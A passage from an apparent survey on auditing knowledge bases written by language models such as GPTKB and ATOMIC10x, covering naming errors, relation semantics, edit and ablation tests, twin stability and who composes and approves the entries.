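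Naming errors do the most damage when a query counts things. Hu and colleagues searched for every x matching "?x memberOf Eurozone". A baseline that treats each distinct label as an entity returned 365 members, GPTKB 2.0 returned 30, and the eurozone has 21. Most of the 365 are presumably the same countries under different names. Each triple could look fine on its own, since both "Germany" and "Federal Republic of Germany" name a member.

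Hu and colleagues attribute the remaining excess to the difficulty of separating countries from their governments. This error is subtler than a duplicate, because France and the French government are different things, and only France is a member of the eurozone. A count of 30 also doesn't guarantee that the list includes all 21 countries, so an auditor should compare the entries with an official list.

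### Whether a relation means the same in every entry

Ghosh and colleagues audited GPTKB v1.5 and found several relations without a fixed meaning. The objects of *children* are sometimes people, as in (Johann Sebastian Bach, children, Carl Philipp Emanuel Bach), and sometimes whole numbers, as in (Johann Sebastian Bach, children, 20). Both uses make sense in English, but a query that counts the objects would count the number 20 as one more child. "Casino" and "cryptocurrency" each appear dozens of times as values of *occupation*.

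Merging relations can also destroy a meaning that was clear in the model's answer. Of 50 triples that Ghosh and colleagues collected and couldn't verify, nine had dubious relations, probably because of the clustering step. The *hasMethod* triple, one of these, is an unusual case for McDermott's test because renaming the relation G1 would make the entry easier to understand. A reader who saw "tt0078588" after G1 might recognise an IMDb number, whereas the English label suggests the wrong meaning.

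Clustering also merged *founder* with *founder of*, two relations with nearly identical names but opposite directions. (Microsoft, founder, Bill Gates) and (Bill Gates, founder of, Microsoft) both make sense. After the merge, the second becomes (Bill Gates, founder, Microsoft), which would mean that Microsoft founded Bill Gates.

GPTKB 2.0 uses a language model to match relations, which should catch more of these errors. But once a relation's label is in the base, the software links every later use of that label to the same relation without another check. Hu and colleagues justify this by saying that relation names seldom have two meanings. That is probably true of *birthDate* but less obviously of *director*, which could mean the director of a film or a member of a company's board. The prompt for describing a new relation also contains only its name, with no example triple. GPT-5.1 has to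 infer what the relation "indicates" from the English label, which it couldn't do if the label were G1073.

The oddest relations have part of the fact in their names. The fact in (Chemnitz, distanceToDresden, 75km) involves two cities and a length, but a triple has room for only two things besides the relation, so GPT-5.1 put Dresden in the relation's name. Similarly, *adjacentTimeZoneWest* includes a compass direction.

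To see what this costs, suppose someone wants the distance from Chemnitz to every city in Saxony for which the base has one. A base can handle this by giving the distance its own identifier, here D1, and splitting the fact into three triples:

```
(D1, from, Chemnitz)
(D1, to, Dresden)
(D1, length, 75km)
```

The query is then:

```
?d from Chemnitz .  ?d to ?city .  ?city locatedIn Saxony .  ?d length ?km
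```

If the base also contains (Dresden, locatedIn, Saxony), this query returns Dresden and 75km. With only the original triple, it returns nothing. No simple rewording of the query helps, because *?city* can only match an entity, and in that triple Dresden is just part of the relation's name. Renaming the relation G1073 would leave a triple that connects Chemnitz with 75km and doesn't mention Dresden.

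A programmer could search the relation names for "distanceTo" and treat whatever follows as a city. That might work for this example, but the program would then depend on how GPT-5.1 happens to spell English phrases, and it would need a different rule for *adjacentTimeZoneWest*.

CycL, the language of Cyc, avoids the problem by letting one expression contain another. *Knowledge Management in the Companion Cognitive Architecture* (2024) represents "Joe likes apples" as `(likesType Joe (FruitFn AppleTree))`. The function *FruitFn* maps a kind of tree to its fruit, so replacing *AppleTree* with a symbol for pear trees turns the statement into one about pears, without the need for a separate relation such as *likesApples*. The query engine treats *distanceToDresden* as a single symbol, so its meaning isn't built from the meanings of "distance" and "Dresden".

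The opposite mistake also occurs. One triple in Hu and colleagues' evaluation, (Victoria Street railway station, distanceFrom, Maitland railway station), names both places but leaves out the distance. The human judge marked it implausible.

Hu and colleagues attribute *distanceToDresden* to squeezing larger facts into triples, not to a failure of disambiguation. They have a point, since *distanceToDresden* and a relation for the distance to Leipzig mean different things, and merging them would be an error. But this means that keeping such relations apart counts as correct in the 91% score for relation splits, and a base with a separate distance relation for every city in the world could score 100%.

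GPTKB 2.0 has 207,633 relations, with an average of about 185 triples each. The number of relations matters for inference because each rule applies to particular relations. For example, a rule might say that if x is located in y, and y is located in z, then x is located in z. If the rule is written only for *locatedIn*, it misses every fact that uses another relation for the same idea. This could be common, since the ten most frequent relations in GPTKB v1.5 include *locatedIn*, *location* and *country*, and a user who wants everything in Germany would probably have to query all three. If the sample is representative, around 19,000 of the relations in GPTKB 2.0 still have at least one duplicate. Some rules also combine two relations, so anyone writing a full set of rules would have to consider about 43 billion ordered pairs, most of them irrelevant, without a list of the relevant ones.

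### Whether the expected inferences hold

Researchers who build ontologies, which are formal definitions of classes and relations, already have a way to test inference. *Black-box Testing of First-Order Logic Ontologies Using WordNet* (2017) applies it to SUMO, a large hand-built ontology. It takes pairs of related words from WordNet, a database of English words and their relations, and turns each pair into two statements. The truth-test states what should hold, for example that every educational process has a teacher as its agent and every teacher is the agent of some educational process. The falsity-test is the negation of that statement. If the truth-test follows from SUMO's axioms, SUMO contains the expected knowledge. If the falsity-test follows, something is wrong. If neither follows, the axioms don't determine whether the statement is true.

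A failed test doesn't always mean the ontology is at fault. People can teach themselves, and a retired teacher may not be teaching anybody, so the example above is too strict. The method also depends on WordNet's pairs and their translation into SUMO's terms being correct.

The GPTKB bases are collections of triples without axioms like SUMO's, so an auditor has to supply a rule and count how often the triples satisfy it. One simple rule is that if x is the spouse of y, then y is the spouse of x. Ghosh and colleagues found that only 16% of the *spouse* triples in GPTKB v1.5 have the reverse triple in the base. Of the 20 relations they examined, *sibling* had the highest rate, at 23%.

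The figures may be this low because the crawl never included a query about the second person, or because the counterpart is present under another name. An exact comparison won't match a triple that uses "Elizabeth II" with one that uses "Queen Elizabeth II", and GPTKB v1.5 has at least 112,000 subjects that it also lists under another name.

To test whether incomplete elicitation was the cause, Ghosh and colleagues prompted GPT-4.1 for the missing counterparts of 100 *spouse* triples. The model gave the right person in 9% of cases, an empty answer in 13%, and a made-up answer in the rest. Asking again would therefore have added far more errors than correct triples.

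They conclude that the model "cannot judge relation symmetry", which goes further than the experiment supports. Naming a person's spouse from memory is a different task from recognising that marriage is mutual, and GPT-4.1 might do the second easily if someone showed it the first triple. The selection also favoured hard cases, since all 100 were missing from the base. In many of them, the second person may be known mainly as someone's husband or wife. The experiment does show that the model can often state a fact in one direction but not the other, so a user can't assume that two people aren't married because a triple is missing.

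A short program could fill the gap by adding the reverse of every *spouse* triple. This would raise the figure to 100% without any new evidence, and every false marriage would appear twice. The base would also no longer be an accurate record of GPT-4.1's output, because the model mostly output something else when prompted.

Automatic repair would be worse for *founder*, *author* and *abbreviation*, which appear symmetric in the base only because of clustering errors. Family relations also wrongly connect fictional characters with real people in more than 4,000 triples. For example, the character Alexander Hamilton in the musical *Hamilton* is married to the character Eliza Hamilton, but the crawl produced a description of the historical woman, who died in 1854. A program that followed the *spouse* link would therefore go from a fictional character to a real person.

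### Where the meaning is carried

An experiment on GPTKB 2.0 shows how much the triples depend on the prose around them. Hu and colleagues gave a language model 1,000 triples to judge, with the ability to search the web for evidence. They ran the test once with the one-sentence description of each subject and once without:

| Verdict | With description | Without description |
|---|---|---|
| True | 92.8% | 80.0% |
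| Plausible | 5.5% | 10.3% |
| Implausible | 1.2% | 2.0% |
| False | 0.5% | 7.7% |

The triples are the same, so the fall from 92.8% to 80% can't come from a difference in how many are true. One likely cause is that the labels don't make clear what the subject is. Given only (Munich, director, Steven Spielberg), a judge could reasonably take Munich for the city and call the triple false. The film's identifier doesn't help a judge, so the judge needs GPT-5.1's English description to tell which Munich is meant. If this explanation is right, the triple has a definite meaning only in combination with that description.

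The description may also sway the judge. Hu and colleagues acknowledge this risk, since a language model wrote the descriptions. The one for Calusa Beach places it in Bahia Honda State Park in the Florida Keys. This tells the judge which beach is meant, but it also nearly confirms that the beach is in Monroe County, Florida. If GPT-5.1 were wrong about the beach, the triple and the description could contain the same mistake.

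Some evidence suggests that human judges also rely on the descriptions. When choosing a model, the team assessed 200 of GPT-5.1's triples by hand without descriptions and judged 83.5% of them true. In the later evaluation of the finished base, where the published examples include a description for each subject, they judged 94.5% true. The samples came from different stages of the project, so the descriptions may not explain the whole gap, but it is about as large as the gap for the language model.

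The split between "plausible" and "false" is less reliable than the overall drop. The team also ran three models as judges on the bare triples, and the share judged true ranged only from 76.2% to 83.9%. But Llama 4 Scout, which used fixed search queries, rated 19.9% of the triples false, while Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which wrote their own queries, rated less than 2% false and most of the rest "plausible".

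A further experiment could separate the two explanations by giving the judge a few other triples about the subject, such as (Munich, instanceOf, film) and a release date, in place of the description. If the share judged true went back up, the triples would be enough to identify the subject; if only the description restored it, the prose would be necessary. Until someone tries this, anyone who exports GPTKB 2.0 should keep the descriptions with the triples and treat them as part of the claim to be checked.

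### Free-text nodes and model-written categories

Many commonsense knowledge bases rely even more heavily on English or another natural language. In ConceptNet, a node is a string with a language code in front. *A Data-Driven Study of Commonsense Knowledge using the ConceptNet Knowledge Base* (2020) shows entries that use the relation *SymbolOf* to link the taxi emoji to `/c/gd/tacsaidh`, the Scottish Gaelic word for a taxi. Some nodes are whole phrases, such as the Vietnamese for "a man running". These entries are easy to parse, and a speaker of the language can understand them. But a node containing only the word "bank" could mean a riverbank or a financial institution until somebody labels the sense.

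Longer phrases are harder still. The invented entry (reading a friend's diary without asking, isJudged, wrong) has an entire act as its subject. "Looking through a friend's journal without permission" means almost the same thing but would be a separate node, while "reading a friend's diary after asking" differs by one word and reverses the moral judgment. Software that merges nodes with similar wording could easily merge the wrong pair. The phrase gets its meaning from its parts, as English phrases generally do, but a query can't reach those parts. It can't find every act that is wrong because the person didn't ask first, just as a query to GPTKB 2.0 can't retrieve the city inside *distanceToDresden*.

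Language models can also write the classes and the hierarchy above the entries, and here too the structure can be weak even when the names are sensible. Ghosh and colleagues had a model generate a taxonomy for GPTKB v1.5 without showing it the knowledge base. Its top-level branches include Science, Technology, Engineering, Mathematics, Arts, Humanities and Social Sciences, along with odder ones such as "food" and "right". When the team placed a random sample of 1,000 entities in the taxonomy, 60% went under Humanities, 23.8% under Arts, 0.2% under Science and 0.0% under Mathematics.

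They interpret this as a mismatch between how the model organises knowledge and what it knows. The taxonomy may also just be a poor fit. People are the largest class, and cities and villages are common too, so Humanities can hardly reach 60% without including many things that aren't fields of study, such as Bavarian villages. McDermott devoted three pages of his 1976 paper to the misuse of "is a", and a branch like this would be a good modern example, because a program that followed the links upward would draw absurd conclusions from reasonable-looking names.

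Duplicate classes can also change the answer to a question. GPTKB v1.5 has about 1.06 million entities in the class *person* and 139,000 in the class *human*. There are 1.31 women for every man in *person* and 0.88 in *human*. Someone studying gender in the knowledge base could therefore report more women than men or fewer, depending on which class they queried.

AutoSchemaKG evaluated its model-written schema by how closely it agreed in meaning with schemas written by people, and the schema did better on this measure. Such agreement shows that the model picks category names much as people do, but not that the categories support correct inferences. Pairs of truth-tests and falsity-tests like those for SUMO would test this more directly.

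### Whether looser meaning is worth it for the coverage

The usual objection to strict semantics is that it takes a lot of work and leaves things out. A curated base contains only the entities and relations that somebody has allowed for. In a sample of 1,000 entities from GPTKB 2.0, Hu and colleagues found that 36.8% were not in Wikidata, and most of these turned out to be real when the team checked. An editor with a short list of approved relations might have had no place for *adjacentTimeZoneWest*, and the fact would have been lost, which seems worse than recording it awkwardly.

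Loose labels are also less of an obstacle now that language models can read them. The GPTKB website includes an agent called GRASP, which turns a question in plain English into a SPARQL query. When asked what Budapest is known for, it finds the entity for Budapest and the relation *notableFor*, then returns a list. Hu and colleagues designed the interface to show the agent's steps and the finished query, so a user can see which relation it chose. This matters because an agent that used *locatedIn* but overlooked *location* would return a tidy but incomplete list.

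The coverage argument is stronger for entities than for relations. GPTKB 2.0 has so many obscure entities because GPT-5.1 kept naming them, and the pipeline would have found most of them even if it had stored distances properly. Wikidata combines broad coverage with a controlled set of relations, and lets editors attach extra details to a statement when a subject and object aren't enough. The obscure entities also have the fewest connections. In GPTKB 2.0, 55.6% of entities occur only once, so few queries that start elsewhere in the base will reach them.

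How loose the entries can be depends on what the user does with them. Someone who opens the page on Chemnitz to read GPT-5.1's entries on the city can easily understand the label *distanceToDresden*. But an emergency planner whose software has to list every town within 80 kilometres of a chemical plant could miss Chemnitz, even though the base contains the correct distance.

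## Testing whether the stored entries are what the system uses

The emergency planner's software takes its list of towns from the knowledge base, so when an editor corrects an entry, the list changes too. GPT-5.1 wrote the entry about Chemnitz but never reads GPTKB 2.0, so if an editor deleted every triple about the city, GPT-5.1 would answer questions about it just as before. Anyone who hopes to control a system through its knowledge base needs to know whether the system uses the stored entries.

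### Smith's two clauses

Smith (1982), in *Procedural Reflection in Programming Languages*, described an assumption he thought most AI researchers shared, and called it the knowledge representation hypothesis. It holds that any machine that behaves intelligently has parts that outside observers naturally read as statements of what the machine knows, and that these parts play a "formal but causal and essential role" in producing the behaviour that shows this knowledge, whether or not anyone reads them that way. We call these two conditions the readability clause and the causal clause.

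Smith's example is a machine that seems to know that dinosaurs were warm-blooded. If the hypothesis is right, an engineer looking inside would find a part that represents this fact. That part would help explain the behavior that led people to credit the machine with the knowledge, such as its answers about where dinosaurs lived and why they died out. "Formal" means that the machine responds only to the shape of its symbols. A program that evaluates `(+ 2 3)` returns 5 without understanding that the numeral 2 stands for a number.

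Smith saw no reason to believe that all knowledge has to work this way, and he doubted that anyone could build even one machine that knows things this way. But an auditor can use the two clauses as tests without accepting them as a theory of intelligence.

Entries stored outside the weights can still fail the test of readability or the test of causal use. An editor can delete GPTKB v1.5's *hasMethod* triple about the series *Connections* without retraining anything, but the triple makes no sense as a statement. The McKinley triple is easy to read, but GPT-4.1 doesn't use it. Causal use also depends on the system. The GRASP agent on the GPTKB website answers questions by querying the base, so a triple that has no effect on GPT-5.1 can still determine GRASP's answer.

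### What happens when someone edits one entry

Suppose an editor changes (BMW, foundingLocation, Munich) to (BMW, foundingLocation, Vienna) and then asks a language model where BMW started. The effect depends on how the model and the base are connected:

| Arrangement | Where the model's answer comes from | Effect of the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic twin | Weights | None |
| Base searched at run time | Weights and retrieved text | The answer changes if the search finds the entry and the model follows it |
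| Base used as training data | Weights | None until someone retrains the model, and perhaps not even then |
| Model trained to look facts up | Mostly the external store | The answer changes if the lookup finds the edited entry |

Editing a twin doesn't change the model, but this isn't a fault, because *Epistemic Twins* proposes the twin as a tool for analysis and auditing. However, correcting the McKinley triple in the twin would not correct GPT-4.1's error about the congressman.

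In retrieval-augmented generation, software searches the knowledge base at run time and puts relevant text in the prompt, and the model then writes its answer. The model still has what it learned in training, so after the edit it has Vienna in the prompt and Munich in its weights.

If developers use the base as training data, the model doesn't use it after training ends, so later edits don't change the model's behaviour. The same is true of written constitutions that developers train into models. Retraining on the edited base might not work either. Models generally have to see a fact many times to learn it reliably, so if thousands of other documents give Munich as the place where BMW began, one edited triple probably won't outweigh them.

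The last arrangement, which is newer, keeps many of a model's facts in an external database. Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025) trained such models in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*. Later work calls them limited-memory language models, which is a better description because the aim is for the weights to hold fewer facts.

The team started with about 3 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of Wikipedia text. GPT-4o marked the facts in 1,000 documents, and a smaller model trained on a filtered set of these examples marked the rest. The resulting database has 54.6 million triples. For a sentence about Napoleon's birth, it holds the date and the place, Ajaccio, while the general knowledge that people have mothers and birthplaces stays in the weights.

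During training, the model sees each lookup followed by the value that the database returns, but it isn't penalised for errors in predicting that value. It therefore has to learn when to look something up and how to continue from the result, but training doesn't reward it for memorising the result. When the trained model writes text, it produces a query containing an entity and a relation. The software inserts the value from the closest match in the database, and the model continues from there.

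Feldman, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Co-LMLM*, keep this way of training and change the query. They write the training rule for predicting text as:

```
loss = − Σ log p(x_t | x_<t),   summed over every position t outside M
```

Here p(x_t | x_<t) is the probability that the model gives to the correct token at position t, given the text before it, and M is the set of positions that the returned facts occupy. Leaving out M means the model is not penalized for failing to predict "Ajaccio". Co-LMLM uses a vector, a list of numbers taken from the model's internal state, instead of a query in words. The software compares this vector with those in the store and copies out the text attached to the closest one.

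This makes the system more accurate but harder to inspect. On PopQA, a set of questions about obscure subjects, a 360-million-parameter Co-LMLM scored 46.5%, compared with 26.6% for a version that queries triples in words. An auditor can read and edit the retrieved text, and each item links to its source document, but the model's query is unreadable.

Editing also takes more work, because the store has a separate item for every place the annotation software marked a fact. If thirty articles mention where BMW started, changing one item leaves twenty-nine that still list Munich.

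### Running an edit test

The table of arrangements gives predictions, and an auditor can check them on a copy of the knowledge base:

1. Choose an entry and collect baseline answers. Ask a direct question, some paraphrases, and a question whose answer depends on the fact without mentioning it. Repeat each question, because a model's answers vary.
2. Change the entry to a plausible false value that never came up in the baseline. Correcting a false entry is a weaker test, because the model may have had the right answer in its weights all along.
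3. Ask the same questions again and log what the system retrieves. Also ask about similar facts that the edit shouldn't affect.
4. Restore the entry and make a control edit, which is the same sort of change to an unrelated entry. Then repeat the original questions.
5. Undo the control edit, check that the baseline answers return, and run the test on a random sample of other entries.

Here is an invented example of the results for a system that searches its base at run time. The control edit moves the founding of Siemens from Berlin to Zurich. The auditor asks each question 20 times and counts the answers that agree with the BMW edit.

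| Question | Answer that fits the edit | Baseline | After the BMW edit | After the control edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where did BMW start? | Vienna | 0 | 19 | 0 |
| Which city was BMW's first home? | Vienna | 0 | 16 | 0 |
| In which country did BMW start? | Austria | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Where did Audi start? | Vienna | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The entry clearly affects the direct answer. The control edit shows that not every change to the base alters the model's answers about BMW, and the Audi question shows that editing the entry didn't change its answers about other carmakers.

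The country question is harder to interpret. If the other 13 answers were "Germany", the model may have ignored the edited triple and relied on its weights, or the search may have returned a different triple, such as (BMW, country, Germany), which the auditor hadn't changed. If the log shows that the Vienna triple was the only relevant text in the prompt, the answer "Germany" probably came from the model's weights.

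Asking about the country resembles Smith's dinosaur example, where people credit the machine with knowledge because of how it answers related questions. If a system repeats an edited entry on request but the edit changes nothing else it does, the system is making little use of the entry.

### Switching the store off

The edit test can show that an entry has an effect, but Smith's causal clause also requires the entries to be essential. One way to test this is to turn off the whole store and see what the model can still do. Zhao and colleagues and Feldman and colleagues both did so, and compared the results with ordinary models that had the same design and training text but no store. These are the results for a 382-million-parameter model from the 2025 work and the 360-million-parameter Co-LMLM, in per cent:

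| Model and test | Ordinary model | Store on | Store off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 model, FactScore | 14.0 | 31.9 | 12.8 |
| 2025 model, T-REx | 52.0 | 58.1 | 38.5 |
| Co-LMLM, FactScore | 10.0 | 34.2 | 18.7 |
| Co-LMLM, T-REx | 46.3 | 47.4 | 27.4 |
| Co-LMLM, PopQA | 16.2 | 46.5 | 13.5 |
| Co-LMLM, SimpleQA | 0.3 | 21.2 | 0.7 |

FactScore is the share of claims in a generated biography that a trusted source supports. In T-REx, the model has to supply a missing word, such as the profession of the Indian screenwriter Jaideep Sahni. SimpleQA is a set of deliberately difficult factual questions.

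Without the store, Co-LMLM loses almost all its correct answers on SimpleQA. The T-REx results are less clear. With the store on, Co-LMLM does hardly better than the ordinary model, so here the store mostly replaces facts that the ordinary model memorised. With the store off, Co-LMLM still completes more than a quarter of the statements. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that some factual knowledge remains in their models' weights, and some of these answers could also be good guesses, since "actor" is a reasonable way to finish a sentence about an Indian celebrity.

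It's less obvious why Co-LMLM, even without the store, writes more accurate biographies than the ordinary model. The training may have left more facts in the weights than intended, or Co-LMLM may write vaguer biographies that contain fewer errors.

Turning off the store also puts the model in a situation it never encountered in training. Feldman and colleagues turned it off by blocking the marker that starts a lookup, which forced the model to keep writing where it would normally have stopped to fetch a fact. Some of the drop could come from this disruption. Deleting individual entries is a cleaner test because lookups keep working for everything else.

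Zhao and colleagues tested deletion on TOFU, a benchmark of 200 fictional authors with 20 questions and answers about each. They deleted the entries for 5% of the data and compared the resulting system with a model that had never seen that 5%. A statistical test showed no significant difference between the two, and performance on the remaining facts and on general questions stayed about the same. NPO, a method that removes facts by further training, reduced the model's general ability somewhat. Co-LMLM also passed the deletion test.

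This is good evidence that the models depended on those entries, but fictional authors are an easy case. Nothing else in the training data mentions them, so deleting the entries removes the only source. Munich's location, by contrast, appears in many places on Wikipedia, and wherever the annotation software failed to mark it as a fact, training encouraged the model to memorise it as usual.

The effect of adding text to an ordinary model's prompt depends heavily on the task. Zhao and colleagues gave a 355-million-parameter GPT-2 model the four most relevant Wikipedia articles for each question. Its T-REx score rose from 28.4% to 75.8%, but its score on biographies rose only from 15.2% to 20.1%. They observed that small models often struggle to use retrieved text and that irrelevant passages can distract them. An auditor who tested this system only with short completions would greatly overestimate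 how much it relies on its articles.

The 2026 results suggest that retrieving the right fact is harder than using it. Feldman and colleagues analysed the PopQA errors of a Co-LMLM with additional web training and found that most came from retrieving the wrong item. Fewer came from not looking anything up, and the model rarely misused a fact it had retrieved. Forcing a lookup before each answer raised scores by up to 9.3 points. If an edit to such a store has no effect, the first thing to check is whether the system retrieved the edited item.

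However, these models had little knowledge in their weights that could conflict with the stored entries. The ordinary 360-million-parameter model answered only 0.3% of SimpleQA questions correctly, so it seldom had a correct answer in its weights to use instead of the retrieved one. A large commercial model whose training data covered BMW's history many times might well reject an entry that says BMW began in Vienna.

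### How closely a twin matches its model

The edit test has to run in the other direction for an epistemic twin. An auditor would change the model, elicit a new twin and check whether the corresponding triples had changed. This requires access to the weights, which outsiders don't have for GPT-5.1. An easier check is to elicit the twin again without changing the model. If the entries change, a difference between two twins may not reflect any difference between the models behind them.

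The Babylon crawls of Giordano and Razniewski were part of a larger study that did this with GPT-4.1-mini. They ran the same crawl ten times on each of three topics:

| Topic | Average number of entities | Exact overlap between two runs | Names with a close match in the other run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ancient Babylon | 1,670 | 0.33 | 58.3% |
| *The Big Bang Theory*, a television comedy | 163 | 0.41 | 61.3% |
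| DAX 40, the German share index | 274 | 0.51 | 69.0% |

The last two columns have different denominators. Exact overlap is the number of names two runs share divided by the number of distinct names in the two runs combined, |A∩B| / |A∪B|. If two runs produce 1,670 names each and the overlap is 0.33, they share about 830 names, which is half of each run. The close-match column gives the share of each run's names that have an identical or nearly identical name in the other.

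For Babylon, allowing for differences in wording raises agreement from about 50% to 58%, a smaller gain than the figures 0.33 and 58.3% suggest. In one pair of runs, 1,060 names from the first were missing from the second, and only 152 had a close match there. Giordano and Razniewski examined 20 missing entities and found that they were missing mainly because the second crawl had never reached the entity that would have led to them. Entities are therefore often missing because of the path the crawl took, so their absence is weak evidence about what the model could state.

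Individual subjects could be even less stable. Hammurabi had 14 triples in one run and 40 in another. The Celestial Bull, a mythical beast, had the same seven triples in two runs and none in the other eight. Ereshkigal, the goddess of the underworld, was more consistent, with the same ten triples in seven of the ten runs.

The study also varied the randomness setting and the language of the Babylon crawl. Raising the randomness setting from 0 to 1 made almost no difference, and 57.2% of names still had a close match. Changing the language mattered far more. Only 28.1% of names matched even after machine translation into English, though the translation probably caused some of the mismatches. The Turkish run produced 412 entities, and the Italian run produced 11,759 before the researchers stopped it. An English twin is therefore best understood as a record of what the model states when prompted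 in English.

Runs with different models still shared 49.7% of names, not far below the 58.3% for repeated runs of a single model. The comparison seems to cover only the three models whose crawls finished, and some of its pairs were runs of the same model. Even so, much of a twin's content may be common to several models, as one would expect if they learned from similar text. Finding the same entry twice is weak evidence that it reflects something distinctive about one model.

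A simple way to get a more stable twin is to keep only what several runs have in common. Giordano and Razniewski kept the entities that appeared in all three runs of a group. When they compared these shared entities between groups, close matches rose to 75%. But each group shared only 564 to 689 entities, so this method discards around 60% of an average run. It is most likely to discard obscure entities, because they recur least often.

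Repeated runs can also agree with each other but not match what the model says in response to other prompts. GPT-4.1 might name McKinley every time the elicitation prompt asks for facts about the district, yet name a living politician when a user asks who to write to. The study left testing differently worded prompts for future work. Until then, an auditor who wants to rely on a particular triple should ask the model about it in several other ways.

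### Knowledge that works without being written down

A model that doesn't use a knowledge base can still have well-organised knowledge in its weights. Budding (2025) argues for this in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, using the philosopher Martin Davies's 1990 account of tacit knowledge. Davies's sense of "tacit" is stricter than Dennett's, and tacit knowledge in this sense falls between two other ways of having a rule or fact.

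On this account, a system has explicit knowledge if it retrieves a stored statement that helps cause its answer. Because this definition requires causal use, GPTKB v1.5 would not count as GPT-4.1's explicit knowledge. At the other extreme, a system merely conforms to a rule if its behaviour happens to fit it. A network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs may fit the rules "pointy ears mean cat" and "slit pupils mean cat" equally well, and we can't tell from its answers alone which it follows, if either.

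Tacit knowledge requires a shared cause for related answers inside the system. Two networks might both complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "To see the Eiffel Tower, travel to" with "Paris". One has memorised the two sentences separately. The other completes both through a single internal mechanism, and only this one has tacit knowledge of where the tower is. Changing that mechanism would change both answers, while in the first network each answer would have to be changed separately.

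Davies set three conditions for tacit knowledge. The inputs and outputs must have meanings, a common mechanism must handle inputs that concern the same fact, and those inputs must share some physical property that triggers the mechanism. He thought neural networks failed the last condition, because "coffee" produces a different pattern of activity in "drinking coffee" than in "a cup of coffee". Budding proposes a weaker condition, that the patterns need only be similar enough to lead to the same processing. Language models plausibly meet this condition, since they represent words with similar meanings by similar vectors.

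The main evidence comes from a 2022 experiment by Kevin Meng and colleagues on GPT-J, an early language model. They disrupted the model's internal activity until it could no longer complete a fact, then restored the activity piece by piece to find which pieces brought back the right answer. They then calculated a small change to the weights at one of those locations, for example to link the Eiffel Tower with Rome. The edited model usually gave the new answer to paraphrased prompts too, and the edit left most unrelated facts unchanged. After a similar edit that moved the tower to Berlin, the model generated text that described passing the Brandenburg Gate on the way there.

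This is an edit test on weights, with much the same checks as for a knowledge base. But a successful edit doesn't prove that the fact was stored where the weights changed. In 2023, Peter Hase and colleagues found that edits in other parts of the network worked about as well. The new weights may override the old fact without replacing it. Budding calls the evidence preliminary for this reason, and because edits sometimes failed to generalise or affected unrelated answers.

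Even given this evidence, a stored fact can probably satisfy the causal clause but fail the readability clause. GPT-J's fact about the Eiffel Tower affects many related answers, but by Kirsh's measure it is far from explicit for a human reader, who has to do substantial research to find it.

A twin can help an auditor choose which facts to trace this way. The auditor could find the McKinley triple by browsing, ask the model about the district in different words to see whether the error persists, and then look for a shared cause in the weights. With GPT-4.1, an outsider can do only the first two steps, because OpenAI doesn't release the weights.

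## Finding out who wrote and who approved the entries

GPT-4.1 composed the McKinley triple, but people also contributed to it. The GPTKB team wrote the prompt, chose the triple format and published the result, and Ghosh and colleagues later judged the triple false. An auditor who asks only who wrote an entry will miss most of this, so it helps to separate four roles:

- Composing: deciding what an entry states and putting it into words.
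- Design: choosing the schema, the prompts or instructions, and the examples in them.
- Rating: judging whether entries are acceptable, usually in a sample.
- Responsibility: answering for the whole base and correcting it when someone reports an error.

At Cyc, the staff of one project filled all four roles, so nobody had much reason to tell them apart. In a crowd-written base, researchers usually design the base, paid workers compose the entries, other workers rate a sample, and the researchers take responsibility for the result. In GPTKB 2.0, GPT-5.1 composes the entries and also does part of the design, because it makes up relations such as *distanceToDresden*.

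### A commonsense graph written by GPT-3

For decades, automatically built knowledge bases were less accurate than those people wrote. In *Symbolic Knowledge Distillation*, West, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2021) claimed the first exception for common-sense knowledge. They compared their results with ATOMIC 2020, a graph of everyday causes and effects that crowd workers wrote. A typical entry in this format is (X attacks Y, HinderedBy, X is restrained), where the first part is an event and the last is an inference about it.

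In ordinary distillation, a small "student" model learns to imitate the output probabilities of a large "teacher" model. West and colleagues had the teacher, GPT-3, write its knowledge out as text, so people could read and reject entries before a student learned from them. They describe the improved teacher with a formula:

```
P(x)  ∝  P_GPT-3(x | prompt) · A(x)
```

The first factor is the probability that GPT-3 writes entry x in response to the prompt. A(x) is 1 if a second model, the critic, accepts the entry and 0 if it doesn't. In practice, this means generating many entries and deleting those the critic rejects.

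To generate events, the team chose 100 good examples from ATOMIC 2020, put ten at random into each prompt as a numbered list, and let GPT-3 continue the list. This gave 165,000 different events, compared with 6,200 in ATOMIC 2020. For each event, a smaller and cheaper version of GPT-3 then wrote ten inferences for each of seven relations. The prompt for *xNeed*, for example, contained ten worked examples and ended with "Prerequisites: For this to happen," so that the natural continuation was something X needed. After removing duplicates and fragments, the team had 6.46 million triples, which they called ATOMIC10x. They estimate that it cost about 6,000 dollars, while ATOMIC 2020 cost about 40,000 dollars for a tenth as many triples.

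GPT-3 wrote the entries, but people wrote the examples in its prompts and designed the seven relations, which came from ATOMIC 2020. West and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that their method "does not require human-authored knowledge".

### What the raters accepted and what the critic removed

To compare the two graphs, the team hired raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Three raters judged each of 3,000 triples from ATOMIC10x and 1,000 from ATOMIC 2020. They could mark a triple as true "always/often", true "sometimes/likely", "farfetched/never", "invalid" or too unfamiliar to judge. The first two answers counted as accepting the triple.

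"Acceptable" is a weaker standard than "true". Under the instructions, "sometimes" included claims that are true only for some people, and raters were supposed to overlook spelling and grammar mistakes. One ATOMIC10x entry states that if X steals his grandfather's sword, his grandfather punishes him. A rater could reasonably accept this even though many grandfathers would not punish him.

To build the critic, the team collected judgments on 10,000 random triples from ATOMIC10x, with one rater for each. They used 8,000 of these to train RoBERTa, a small language model, to predict whether a rater would accept a triple, and kept the rest for tuning and testing. They then scored the whole graph and discarded the triples with the lowest scores. The raters' verdicts depended on how much the team discarded:

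| Graph | Triples | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATOMIC 2020, written by people | 0.6M | 86.8% | 11.3% |
| ATOMIC10x, unfiltered | 6.5M | 78.5% | 18.7% |
| ATOMIC10x, lightest filter | 5.1M | 88.4% | 9.5% |
| ATOMIC10x, second filter | 4.4M | 91.5% | 6.8% |
| ATOMIC10x, third filter | 3.0M | 95.3% | 3.8% |
| ATOMIC10x, strictest filter | 2.5M | 96.4% | 2.7% |

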